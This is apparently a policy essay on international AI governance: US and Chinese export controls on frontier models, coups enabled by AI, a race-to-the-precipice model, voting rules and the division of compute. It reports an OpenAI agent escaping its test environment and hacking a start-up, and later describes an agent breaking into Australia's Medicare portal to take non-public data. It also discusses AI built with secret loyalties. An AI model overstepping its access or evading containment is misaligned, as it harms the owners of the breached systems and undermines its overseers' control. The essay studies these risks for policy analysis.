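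Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the legal question seems to remain open. Meanwhile, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, apparently without receiving such a letter. OpenAI had good reason to agree, since it had just watched a competitor lose its best product overnight.

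### How allies reacted, and what Anthropic agreed to

The European Union had negotiated for weeks over access to Mythos. Anthropic made an offer in early June, but the directive cancelled it within days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). G7 leaders met in Evian, France, the following week. Newsday (2026) reports that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, called it a "good thing" that Washington recognised the danger of such models but described its response as "strictly nationalist". Britain asked for an exemption but did not get one. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, asked for "broad and inclusive" access, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026).

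This alarm led Macron to promise more money for French AI in case cooperation broke down. The G7 leaders also discussed a "trusted partners" scheme that would give selected foreign countries or companies access to advanced American models, as Stargardter reported in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*.

On 26 June Lutnick exempted more than a hundred American companies and agencies, including their foreign employees, from the controls on Mythos 5. On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and the public could use Fable again the next day. According to his letter, which 9to5Mac quotes, Anthropic had agreed in return to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on protocols for future releases. It also promised officials earlier and wider access to new models before release. The restriction lasted 18 days, but the government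 will probably influence later models for much longer.

The US government does not seem to have imposed similar controls on a model since then. In July two members of Congress, one from each party, introduced an "AI Kill Switch Act" after an OpenAI agent escaped from its test environment and hacked a start-up. DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch' to stop rogue AI models* (2026) describes the call for a government shutdown power that led to the bill.

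The next dispute was over a company's decision, as no export control was in force by then. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved partners only. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* relays a Financial Times report that the company had declined to give Britain's AI Security Institute the model for pre-release testing, although similar American organisations got access. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* adds that the EU's cybersecurity agency began testing the older Mythos 5 in September, after months of talks. A foreign government that wants to test an American model may therefore need the consent of both Washington and the developer.

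### China's draft and the American chip rule

On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, along with others in biomedicine and solar power. *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the draft would prohibit exporting the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and agents designed for national defence. Exporting models with at least 2 trillion parameters, or with certain world-leading capabilities, could require a licence. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max both exceed that size.

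China's draft treats remote use in the opposite way from the American directive. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that foreigners could still use a restricted Chinese model through a website, an app or a programming interface. But a company would need permission to install one on a foreign customer's own servers. Installation would give the customer control of the technology, whereas a hosted service stays under the control of a Chinese company that Beijing can regulate, so access to it is easier to withdraw.

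Technology already released as open source or published in papers would be exempt. New open-source releases of controlled technology would require a licence, which the ministry promises to grant almost as soon as the developer applies. That would be a light burden, but it would also allow officials to refuse licences later. Reuters reported in July that Chinese authorities had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models.

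The ministry also promises to ease exports for joint projects among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Xinhua. This may well help poorer members, but it would also make access depend partly on membership in a body that Beijing proposed, which is hard to reconcile with the April call's objection to "small circles". The ministry says the revision is not directed at any country.

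*商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), from China's Ministry of Commerce, has required exporters to register transfers of the listed technologies since the day it was announced. Public consultation closed on 15 November, and the ministries do not seem to have published a final list. Their procedure compares well with Lutnick's letter in one respect, because companies could read the proposed thresholds and object to them before the licence requirement began.

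The third measure restricts Chinese developers' access to computing power abroad. They had been renting time in foreign data centres on Nvidia chips that they could not legally import. Since 19 November, a US rule has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Because the licence is for the chips, the government apparently does not have to argue that each remote session is an export. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects to need a year or more between major releases if it loses such access entirely, twice as long as now.

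| Measure | What requires a licence | How the government introduced it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Any foreign person's access to either model | Confidential letter to one company | Lifted on 30 June |
| China's draft on 23 AI technologies | Transfer abroad of restricted technology, including some large models | Published draft with a month for comments | Registration in force, final list pending |
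| US rule on remote use of chips | Advanced chips in data centres that supply significant compute to Chinese companies | Interim rule, in force before a final version | In force, while Congress considers stricter chip controls |

### Coercion of dependent states

The argument about coercion assumes that a state relies on foreign AI for important work, that it could not replace that AI quickly, and that the supplier's government could cut off access and would accept the consequences. If all three are true, the supplier's government can demand concessions and may not need to make an open threat.

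The directive proved that a cutoff can happen within hours, but customers could still switch to Anthropic's older models or to competitors. There is no evidence that Washington demanded anything from its allies in return for access. A cutoff would do far more harm if a country ran its hospitals and tax office on a single foreign system, or if the US government cut off every American model at once.

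Macron responded to the threat by arguing that a cutoff would destroy the supplier's market, because nobody would buy American AI that could disappear overnight. Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes*, compares the cutoff to the Snowden leaks of 2013, when Kerry was acting commerce secretary. After Europeans learned how much American intelligence agencies could obtain from American internet companies, Angela Merkel, then German chancellor, called for a "European internet". But American companies still dominate the cloud market. Macron's deterrent therefore looks weak, since customers can stay with a supplier for a decade despite their anger. Cheap Chinese models may change this by giving customers an alternative, though customers who switched would then depend on Beijing.

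### Seizing power with few helpers

Control over AI could also threaten the people of the country that has it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, 2025) observes that anyone who wants to seize power illegally has always needed many others to cooperate. Soldiers have to follow orders and officials have to keep the state running, and enough refusals can defeat a coup. If AI systems could do this work, a leader would need far fewer willing people. For a coup to succeed this way, the systems would also have to obey the leader rather than the law, and nobody else could notice the plan in time or have AI strong enough to resist it.

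Davidson and colleagues describe three routes to this position. A head of state or company could openly replace staff with AI systems loyal to that person. Someone at a developer could build a secret loyalty into its AI systems, which might then pass it on to later models they help train. A small group could keep the most capable AI for itself and use it to plan, persuade and hack better than any opponent. The argument applies to elected leaders who want to stay in office as well as to outsiders who want to take it.

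Current AI cannot replace an army or a civil service, and a coup also has to control physical places such as parliaments and airfields. The argument concerns more capable future systems, and once they can do all this work it would be too late to write the rules. Its weakest premise may be that nobody would notice a coup being prepared. Hundreds of engineers work on a frontier model, and one of them could tell a journalist, although a company that had automated most of its research would have fewer potential witnesses.

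A dispute earlier in 2026 bears on the premise about loyalty. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon labelled the company a "supply chain risk", and on 5 June a presidential directive told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. People worried about coups should regret losing such limits, which are among the few obstacles to an official misusing an obedient AI. But Anthropic is unelected too, and Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told DW that the company seemed to be taking over "the functions of a government". Both worries are reasonable, and legislation that bound both the government and its suppliers would address them better than a contract.

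### Mistakes that nobody can correct

A few people who decide in secret are more likely to act on bad evidence, even if they mean well, and the people harmed by the decision cannot make them reconsider it. Anthropic says that the government gave it only verbal evidence in June, and that it later found in its own tests that other public models, including weaker ones, could do what Fable did in the report that caused the alarm. If so, the directive took a product away from hundreds of millions of people without making an attack any harder.

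The company has a stake in how these events are judged. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, described the danger as grave and accused Anthropic of putting its product before safety. On the first day, an official told Axios for its *Scoop* that the lockdown might be needed only until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps for a few weeks. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from the quick reversal whether Lutnick corrected a mistake or ended a precaution as planned, and that uncertainty is a drawback of the procedure. Rozenshtein wants Congress to set standards and a defined process for such decisions. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for something similar days before the letter arrived, with outside assessment of the risks and protection against political favouritism.

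### The case for having few holders

The main argument for concentration is that every additional holder of a dangerous capability increases the chance that something goes wrong. If each holder independently has a 5 per cent chance of misusing a model or letting it escape, the chance that at least one does so is 40 per cent with ten holders and 64 per cent with twenty.

Having several holders of advanced AI can be dangerous even if all of them mean well. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group whose members can each take the same risky step alone. If they judge the danger differently, the most optimistic member will act, so the group acts more often than its average member thinks wise.

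Keeping the number of holders small is harder than advocates of concentrated control suggest. Kimi K2.7, one of the models that matched Fable in Anthropic's tests, is Chinese, so an American licence could not have kept it from anyone. Chatham House's experts also doubt that restrictions can fully stop such technology from spreading. They object that shutting out allied testing institutes leaves everyone with less evidence about the risks.

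### The race model

Having fewer developers might also reduce the pressure to hurry. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this idea. Each of n teams has a skill c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first transformative AI. That AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

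A team values its own safe success at 1, a rival's safe success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows how skilled any team is, including their own. A team that raises its safety by a small amount ε gains ε ÷ n, because it wins one time in n and its AI is then slightly more likely to be safe. But its chance of winning falls by ε ÷ μ, and each win it loses costs it e × s, the difference in value between its own safe success and a rival's. No team wants to change its choice when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

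s = μ ÷ (n × e)

or at s = 1 if the formula gives a higher number. The risk of disaster is 1 − s, so it increases with the number of teams and with their enmity. It decreases as μ grows, because skill then matters more to the result than cutting corners does.

Now suppose that everyone knows everyone's skill, and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. The second team can overtake by accepting a safety level just below s − Δ, and it will do so if it values that more than losing, which is worth (1 − e) × s. To stay ahead, the leader must therefore keep its safety level at or below Δ ÷ e. As the lead shrinks, this limit falls from complete precautions to almost none.

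The next table gives the average risk of disaster in both situations when μ is 1.

| Number of teams | e = 1, skills unknown | e = 1, skills known | e = 0.5, skills unknown | e = 0.5, skills known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% | 0% | 42% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% | 60% | 67% |
| 10 | 90% | 91% | 80% | 82% |

Increasing the number of teams from two to five raises the risk in every column, and knowing the rivals' skills raises it in every row. Halving the enmity reduces the risk a great deal with two teams but much less with ten. However, adding teams can lower the risk if each team knows only its own skill and cares little about losing. In that case, the risk falls from about 33 per cent with two teams to about 17 per cent with five, because the best of five teams is usually more skilled than the best of two and can take more precautions and still win.

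These percentages are not forecasts, and several of the assumptions behind them are doubtful. The model has a single finish line, but in the real market the leading developer typically loses its lead within months. That could change if one company's AI sped up its own research so much that nobody could catch up. In the model, any team can also achieve complete safety by going slowly enough, and a team with no rivals always does. In reality, no developer knows how to guarantee that a very capable system is safe, and a sole developer might be careless. The model therefore probably overstates the benefit of having only one developer.

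The model's most important omission for the present question is what the winner does after winning. In the model, the only bad outcome for the world is an accident, so a winner that makes itself dictator counts as a success. Because the model leaves out the dangers that worry Davidson and colleagues, it cannot show that concentration is better overall.

It also treats the number of teams and their enmity as fixed, but an attempt to reduce the number of teams can increase both. After the June directive, Macron promised to fund competitors to the American companies. Kerry counts some 46 countries that have put public money into about 135 sovereign AI projects, many of which must have begun before the directive. Most of these projects will never come near the frontier, but a government that wants fewer competitors should hesitate before giving other countries a reason to join the race.

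### What this means for the sixteen societies

The sixteen societies want AI to stay under human control, but they also oppose monopolies and exclusive circles. If ending a monopoly means more states and companies build their own frontier models, it will reduce domination but may well increase misuse and racing. The societies do not mention this conflict. Washington's policy has the opposite weakness. Keeping the best models under American control limits the number of holders but requires everyone else to trust the United States.

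Part of the conflict disappears if more people share decisions about the same few models instead of each getting their own. Suppose one official wrongly orders a shutdown in 20 per cent of doubtful cases. Five equally reliable officials who judge independently and decide by majority would wrongly order one in about 6 per cent. The benefit shrinks if all five rely on the same faulty report, and a committee may be too slow in an emergency. Shared control also requires the owner's consent, and neither Washington nor Beijing seems likely to give foreigners a vote on its best models. Shared control is therefore more likely to start inside a country, for example by requiring a second agency or a court to confirm a shutdown within days.

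Outside testing requires less of the owner, since testers need only temporary access and no vote. British and American government testers examined Fable's safeguards before its launch, but this did not prevent the June dispute, partly because developers and governments have no common standard for how serious a weakness is. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the G7 for an international forum to set accepted testing standards, which would be preferable to a standard written by the companies it applies to. But Britain's reported exclusion from Mythos 5.1 shows that testers who depend on invitations can lose access, so outside testing needs a legal basis.

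Guaranteed access would reduce the danger of coercion most directly. A supplier and its government could promise to give notice and reasons before cutting off access, and to let an independent body hear appeals. The G7's trusted partners scheme could include such terms, though Chatham House expects it to increase fears of a gap between countries with access and those without. A month's notice in June would have given customers abroad time for an orderly move to other models. But no government that fears an imminent attack will agree to wait a month, so the promise would need an emergency exception, which Lutnick would very probably have used.

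## Equal participation in making the rules

The sixteen societies want all countries to take part equally in governing AI, but they do not say what taking part involves. It can mean being present while others negotiate, being heard (so that others have to answer a country's proposals and sometimes change the text because of them), having a vote, or having the experts and staff to use a seat and a vote well.

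A participant can have one of these without the others. Companies have no vote at the UN, but a large one may get more of its wording into a text than many governments do. UNCTAD's *Global collaboration for inclusive and equitable AI* (2025) observes that only large companies have the resources to argue their case in every forum. Governments, for their part, do not always use their votes. When the UN General Assembly appointed its scientific panel on AI, 74 of the 193 member states abstained or did not vote. Some may have been content with either result, and others may have had nobody in New York following the subject.

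Expertise is the hardest of the four to supply. Suppose a draft treaty covers every model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. An engineer on a delegation would ask whether a developer could train a large model, distil it into a smaller one and argue that only the smaller one's training counts. Delegations without an engineer have to rely on somebody else's account of the clause when they vote on it. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that most countries, including many advanced economies, cannot assess frontier models or take a meaningful part in governing them.

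### The 118 countries

According to a widely quoted figure, 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, are absent from major discussions of AI governance. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, made the figure widely known in April 2025. UN Geneva's *AI's $4.8 trillion future* (2025) described these countries as missing from the global discussions altogether.

The number is older and narrower than that. It comes from the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), which UNCTAD credits. The advisory body chose seven initiatives outside the UN and counted the countries that were party to each:

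- the OECD's AI principles (2019)
- the G20's AI principles (2019)
- a ministerial declaration of the Global Partnership on AI (2022)
- a statement by G7 ministers (2023)
- the Bletchley Declaration, from the first AI safety summit (2023)
- the Seoul ministerial declaration, from the second (2024)
- the group that drafted the Council of Europe's AI treaty (2022 to 2024)

A total of 118 countries were party to none of the seven initiatives. They included 48 of the 54 African states, 44 of 54 in Asia and the Pacific and 25 of 33 in Latin America and the Caribbean, but only one of 23 in Eastern Europe and none of the 29 in the Western group. Only the seven members of the G7 were party to all seven initiatives, which was close to automatic because the initiatives included a G7 statement that no other country could issue.

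The advisory body left out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions from 2024, all of which were open to almost every state. So the 118 countries took part in some discussions, but they were outside the groups of mostly rich countries that had written much of the early text on AI.

The figure is still correct for those seven initiatives up to September 2024, but it is out of date as a description of global discussions, because all 193 UN member states had a place at the UN's dialogue in Geneva in July 2026. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* calls it the first international AI forum where every member state had a place. Nobody seems to have updated the count to include the declarations governments have signed since 2024. A new count would probably be lower, but it would still measure only the first of the four levels,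 and at most a little of the second.

### Why outsiders should have a say

A country without influence over the rules has a grievance only if it was entitled to some. The usual basis for such a claim is the all-affected principle, which holds that everyone affected by a decision should be able to influence it. Fung and Gray's *The All-Affected Principle* traces the idea to a maxim in Justinian's code of Roman law, and many people credit its modern use to the political scientist Robert Dahl. The argument is that people need a say in decisions to protect their interests. Since a decision can harm people outside a border as badly as those inside it, the border alone is no reason to exclude them.

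In *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives*, the philosopher Robert Goodin takes this reasoning further than most people would. He argues that we can't choose voters by who is actually affected, because that depends on what the voters decide, which depends on who the voters are. We can only identify beforehand the people whom a decision might affect. For many decisions that means everyone in the world, so Goodin concludes that everyone should have a vote on them through representatives.

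Dahl had already noticed that the consequences could be odd. Each decision would need its own electorate, since a new school and a new building rule affect different people in the same town. Dahl also repeated a Latin American friend's half-serious suggestion that the friend's people should vote in US elections because the results matter so much to them. Fung and Gray reply that outsiders can have influence without a vote, through a right to speak or through a duty on decision-makers to examine how their decisions affect them.

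The sixteen societies want equal participation, but decisions rarely affect people equally. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* points out that if the right to take part rests on interests, it is not at all obvious that everyone should have the same right. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, accept this and argue that the weight of a person's vote should depend only on how much the decision affects that person's interests. The all-affected principle is the best-known argument for including every country, but it also counts against giving every country the same vote on everything.

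A rival principle gives a say only to those subject to a law. It fits ordinary elections better, but it would give most of the world no say in American or Chinese rules for AI developers. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, conclude that being subject to a law is best treated as one way of being affected by it.

Neither principle determines when a country should obey an existing international institution. Buchanan and Keohane (2006) address that problem in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*. They define a legitimate institution as one that has the right to rule, whether or not people believe it does. Its officials must be morally justified in making rules, and its members must have a reason to follow even the rules they dislike, as members of a club do once they have agreed to its rules.

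Buchanan and Keohane deliberately set this standard lower than justice. People disagree about what justice requires, so if they supported only perfectly just institutions, they could hardly agree on any, and the world would lack the institutions it needs to become more just. But the standard is higher than the consent of states. Many governments are undemocratic and abuse their own citizens, so it is hard to see how their consent could give an institution the right to rule. A poor country may also consent only because staying out would harm it too much.

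The standard they propose instead has three parts. Democratic states must continue to consent to the institution. It must respect basic human rights, do more good than the feasible alternatives and roughly keep to its own stated aims and procedures. It must also be open enough that outsiders can check all this, dispute its goals and get them revised. A UN institution for AI would not pass merely because 193 governments had founded it, while a small body, such as the G7's proposed scheme for trusted partners, could pass if it published its reasons and answered critics.

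In July, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, two coalitions of civil society groups, wrote in their *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) that "the emerging AI order lacks legitimacy". They complain that communities in the South supply labour, minerals, energy and water to the AI industry but have no voice in it, and that others keep most of the gains. By Buchanan and Keohane's standard, the lack of voice counts against legitimacy, at least if critics have no way to be heard. The unequal gains are a matter of justice, and an unjust institution can still deserve support while its members reform it.

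### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an AI agent belonging to OpenAI broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent was researching medical spending, and early on 19 June, Australian time, it tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute. It then went to the Medicare statistics portal, got the server to carry out its instructions, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

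OpenAI's security team had a record of the incident by 12 August, after a review of "billions" of training and evaluation runs. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. The email went to an address for tips from the public, where staff first saw it a day and a half later. The news reached the prime minister's office nine days after the email was sent, so the Australian government was responsible for a small part of the delay.

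Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026) reports that Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, said the agent had reached only aggregated statistics and no individual's medical data. Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026) reports that the model was for internal use and lacked the safeguards of OpenAI's public products. Because OpenAI had not released the model, Australia had no opportunity to approve or refuse it, and even a strict law on AI products would not have covered it.

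The principle applies to Australians because they were affected, but whether it entitled them to a say depends on the decision. One decision was to let an agent with weak safeguards reach the internet. Nobody could have known beforehand that the agent would end up in an Australian server rather than a Brazilian one, which supports Goodin's extension of the principle from people actually affected to people possibly affected. But this extension is of little direct use, because the world cannot vote on billions of training runs. People outside the company can only influence the general rules about which safeguards a developer needs and who inspects them, and Australia's claim to a say in those rules is about as strong as any other country's.

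OpenAI's other decision was when to tell Australia. Australia had a far stronger claim in this decision than almost anyone else, because it owned the portal and needed to close the security hole before someone with worse intentions found it. A duty to notify the victim within a few days would have been enough to protect that interest, without giving Australia a vote.

Under the rival principle, Australians would have had no claim to a say in the American rules that governed OpenAI's laboratory, since they are not subject to them. They could rely only on their own law, and ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that it is unclear whether the breach broke any Australian law. This seems a good reason to prefer the all-affected principle for AI, since an agent can cross a border in seconds but the law that governs its developer usually applies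 only in the developer's own country.

Australia was not one of the 118 countries. It belongs to the OECD and the G20 and has its own AI safety institute. Membership in these forums did not help it in June, because none of them had created a binding duty to report such an incident. The case is therefore weak evidence that a seat in such forums would protect the countries that still lack one.

Pearlman's *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, used the breach to argue for global safeguards. He also announced a national regulator in November. Its standards would cover every stage of a model's development, require rapid notice of incidents and apply to all frontier companies wanting to operate in Australia. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds that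 the government accepted 18 recommendations from a rapid review, including one to make it a crime for developers not to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from doing harm.

OpenAI apologised, and local media reported that it would send its chief strategy officer to a parliamentary inquiry. Australia could get this response because it is a rich country with many customers. UNCTAD notes that technology companies have less need for good relations with smaller countries. If a country with few paying users passed the same law, a company might leave.

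### Counting votes

If countries vote on common rules, someone has to decide how much each vote counts. Votes could be weighted by compute, on the grounds that rules about frontier AI are useless unless the owners of the chips follow them. Based on the UN panel's estimate, the United States would then have 75 of every 100 votes, China 15 and the other 191 countries together 10. These 191 countries are assumed for now to vote as a bloc.

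The United States decides everything alone if the quota is 51 votes, or even 67. At a quota of 80, nothing can pass without the United States, but it also needs the support of either China or the bloc. Political scientists often measure power in such cases with the Banzhaf index. To calculate it, they list every coalition large enough to pass a proposal and mark each member whose departure would make the coalition too small. A voter's index is its share of all the marks.

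At a quota of 80, three coalitions can pass a proposal:

- The United States and China have 90 votes, and both are decisive.
- The United States and the bloc have 85, and both are decisive.
- All three have 100, and only the United States is decisive, because it still reaches 80 if either of the others leaves.

That makes five marks, three for the United States and one each for China and the bloc. The same method works for other quotas.

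| Quota | Who can pass a proposal | United States | China | All others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 or 67 | The United States alone | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 80 | The United States with China or the bloc | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |
| 90 | The United States with China | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 95 | Only all three together | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

A party's voting power can differ greatly from its share of the votes. China has 50% more votes than the bloc of 191 countries, but the two have equal power when the quota for passing a decision is 80. Raising the quota to 90 leaves the bloc with no power, even though a higher quota looks like a concession to the weaker parties. At 95, all three parties have equal power because each can block any decision, although the largest has five times as many votes as China.

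The International Monetary Fund already uses weighted voting. Votes depend largely on economic size, and the most important decisions require 85 per cent of them, so the United States, with about 16.5 per cent, can block those decisions alone.

The UN General Assembly gives each state one vote. If a proposal needs a simple majority of all 193 members, any 97 can pass it. The 97 least populous members have roughly 4 per cent of the world's people and hardly any of its compute. If votes were proportional to population, India and China would together have about 35 per cent of them and the United States about 4 per cent.

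| Rule | What counts as equal | Who gains most |
|---|---|---|
| Votes by compute | Units of computing power | The United States |
| One state, one vote | Governments | Small states |
| Votes by population | People, if their governments speak for them | India and China |
| Votes by effect | Interests at stake | Whoever the decision would hurt or help most |
| Unanimity | Each member's right to refuse | Whoever prefers no rule |

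So a demand for "equal" participation could mean any of these rules, and the societies do not choose between them. Allocating votes by compute is the hardest to defend on principle, because it would give the most say to those who create the risk. Allocating them by effect comes closest to the all-affected principle, but someone would have to estimate the effects before each vote, and governments would dispute the estimates.

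### Objections to equal votes for states

Giving each state one vote can leave people with very unequal influence. Nauru has about 12,000 inhabitants and India more than 1.4 billion, so a Nauruan counts for over 100,000 times as much as an Indian. Defenders of the rule can argue that small states need protection, since other states could always ignore Nauru if votes were allocated by population. This is a fair point, but it supports giving small states some extra weight, not necessarily this much.

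A double majority is a compromise between giving each state one vote and weighting votes by population. The Council of the European Union passes most laws only if 55 per cent of the member states agree and those states have at least 65 per cent of the EU's population. If a global rule on AI needed the support of 97 states with half the world's people, neither the 97 least populous states nor the seven most populous, which have about half the world's people, could pass it on their own.

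The second majority could also be one of compute, which would make it more likely that those who have to follow a rule support it. The effect depends on the threshold. If the states in favour must hold half the world's compute, the United States has a veto. If they must hold only 20 per cent, China and the rest of the world can pass a rule without the United States, which would itself need the support of 96 other states to pass one.

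None of this helps people whose governments do not represent them. An Iranian or North Korean vote on surveillance technology may reflect what the police want rather than what the people under surveillance want. One remedy is to give seats to groups other than governments. At the International Labour Organization, each country sends two government delegates, one employer delegate and one worker delegate, and each delegate votes separately. A similar body for AI could seat researchers, consumers and the people who label training data.

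Governments can fill seats meant for civil society with their allies. China, for example, could plausibly nominate the China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) to speak for researchers, despite CAST's duties to the Party. Industry groups are no more representative. UNCTAD finds that even the most inclusive of them have at most a few hundred members, mainly from developed countries. Civil society seats would therefore need an independent check on who holds them. Without one, giving these groups a right to speak and publish objections may be safer than giving them a vote.

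Large bodies are also slow to act, while AI develops quickly. Brookings' *Network architecture for global AI policy* argues that it is too early to consolidate international AI governance and that many decentralised efforts can adapt faster. The UN's scientific panel produced its preliminary report in less than a year, but reports are not binding, and governments would take much longer to agree on a treaty. A large body could agree on general rules and elect a small council to apply them, with seats for each region. Most countries would then give up urgent decisions but keep control of who made them.

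Lefkowitz (2016), in *Democracy, Legitimacy, and Global Governance*, goes further and denies that global institutions have to be democratic at all. On this view, they can be legitimate because of the good they do, and countries do not yet depend on each other enough to need a common order that seriously erodes their sovereignty. Lefkowitz wrote this before AI agents could break into a foreign government's server on their own. Dependence of this kind is likely to grow, though one minor breach does not refute the argument. Someone must also establish that an institution does good, and the people it affects are often the first to know when it does not.

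Regional blocs are the most practical response to several of these problems. In The Global's *The Politics of Inevitability* (2026), Emrys Schoemaker of the Geneva Graduate Institute describes how, within two weeks in July, states with little capacity were presented with competing American, Chinese and UN models of AI governance, whose backers all sought their support. Schoemaker thinks these states can avoid choosing a patron by pooling their resources regionally. Ten countries that cannot each afford an expert on frontier models may be able to share three. A bloc also has more bargaining power. In the example with compute, if the 191 other countries split up, the United States needs only half of their ten votes to reach 80, and it can seek out the half that is easiest to win over. However, a member may have to vote for the bloc's position against its own, and the largest member may dominate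 the rest.

The most direct objection is that those who build the systems can ignore the vote. The United States lost the vote on the UN's panel and did not have to change anything. No voting rule can fix this by itself, and whether powerful states would accept one depends on what they get in return. But companies need customers, which is why Australia expects to be able to enforce its standards without a vote in Washington or California. If several countries adopted the same standards and closed their markets to any company that broke them, a developer would have more to lose than if one country acted alone. This would work best for countries with money to spend on AI, since the poorest countries' markets may be too small to deter a developer even when combined.

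## Fair access to AI and the capacity to build and test it

A fair procedure does not guarantee a fair outcome. A country can have its full say under a fair voting rule and still have no chips, no engineers and a chatbot that misunderstands its main language. A fair outcome can also come from an unfair procedure. If a foreign foundation gave every country exactly the computing power it needed without consulting any of them, the shares would be fair, but the recipients could still object that they had no say in the decision.

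At the UN in September 2026, governments asked for both a say in AI rules and fair outcomes. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) quotes Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, who wants rules "that every State has had the opportunity to shape". Tarique Rahman, the prime minister of Bangladesh, asked instead for technology transfer, skills and affordable access. According to a Reuters report carried by Dunya News, *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), 128 delegations raised AI at the UN in 2026, up from five in 2022.

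### What there is to share

Use of a finished model is the easiest thing to share, because serving one more user takes only the computing needed for the answers. Compute is harder to share, since an hour of chip time used by Kenya is unavailable to Peru. Teachers keep the skills they pass on, though their students may emigrate. To test a model, a government needs skilled staff and often access that only the developer can grant. Income from AI includes wages, taxes, profits and payment for raw materials, which is why the Congolese prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, linked AI infrastructure to her country's cobalt. People who never use AI also need protection from harm, as the breach of Australia's Medicare portal showed.

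Some of these goods conflict. Slowing frontier AI development might protect everyone, but it could also preserve the lead of those already at the frontier. Pakistan's foreign minister, Mohammad Ishaq Dar, took calls for a slowdown seriously but warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Nigeria's vice-president, Kashim Shettima, was less patient with such calls and refused to "surrender our technological future to paranoia".

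### Dividing 600 chips

Even when everyone agrees on what to share, they can disagree about what a fair share is. Suppose a public fund has 600 AI chips to divide among four countries. Country A has no chips of its own, B has 100, C has 200 and D has 900. A country needs 350 chips to test a good model and then run it for its schools and hospitals.

| Standard | A | B | C | D | Countries that newly reach 350 |
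|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the division | 0 | 100 | 200 | 900 | |
| Equal shares | 150 | 250 | 350 | 1,050 | 1 |
| Priority to the worst off | 300 | 300 | 300 | 900 | 0 |
| Enough for as many as possible | 200 | 350 | 350 | 900 | 2 |

Equal shares are simple and hard to manipulate, but they give a quarter of the chips to D, which has plenty, and leave A as far behind the others as before. Under strict priority to the worst off, the fund gives each chip to whichever country has the fewest at that point. A gains the most under this rule, but none of the three poorer countries can run the model. A milder version gives poorer countries extra weight but allows exceptions where a chip would do far more good elsewhere.

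The philosopher Harry Frankfurt defended the third standard in 1987, arguing that morality requires everyone to have enough, not the same amount. Here the fund can bring any two of the three poorer countries up to 350, which leaves the third with 200. The standard does not determine which country loses, so the fund would need a fair procedure, such as a lottery. It also allows D to keep a lead of any size, and somebody has to set the minimum.

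With 750 chips, the second and third standards would both leave each of the three with 350. The standards therefore differ because chips are scarce and because of the assumption that 300 chips are of little use. That assumption is roughly true for large models, which cannot run without enough memory, so the third standard suits compute fairly well. It suits skills less well, because a country with two AI engineers benefits from a third engineer whatever the official minimum. This is a reason to train people from the worst-off countries first.

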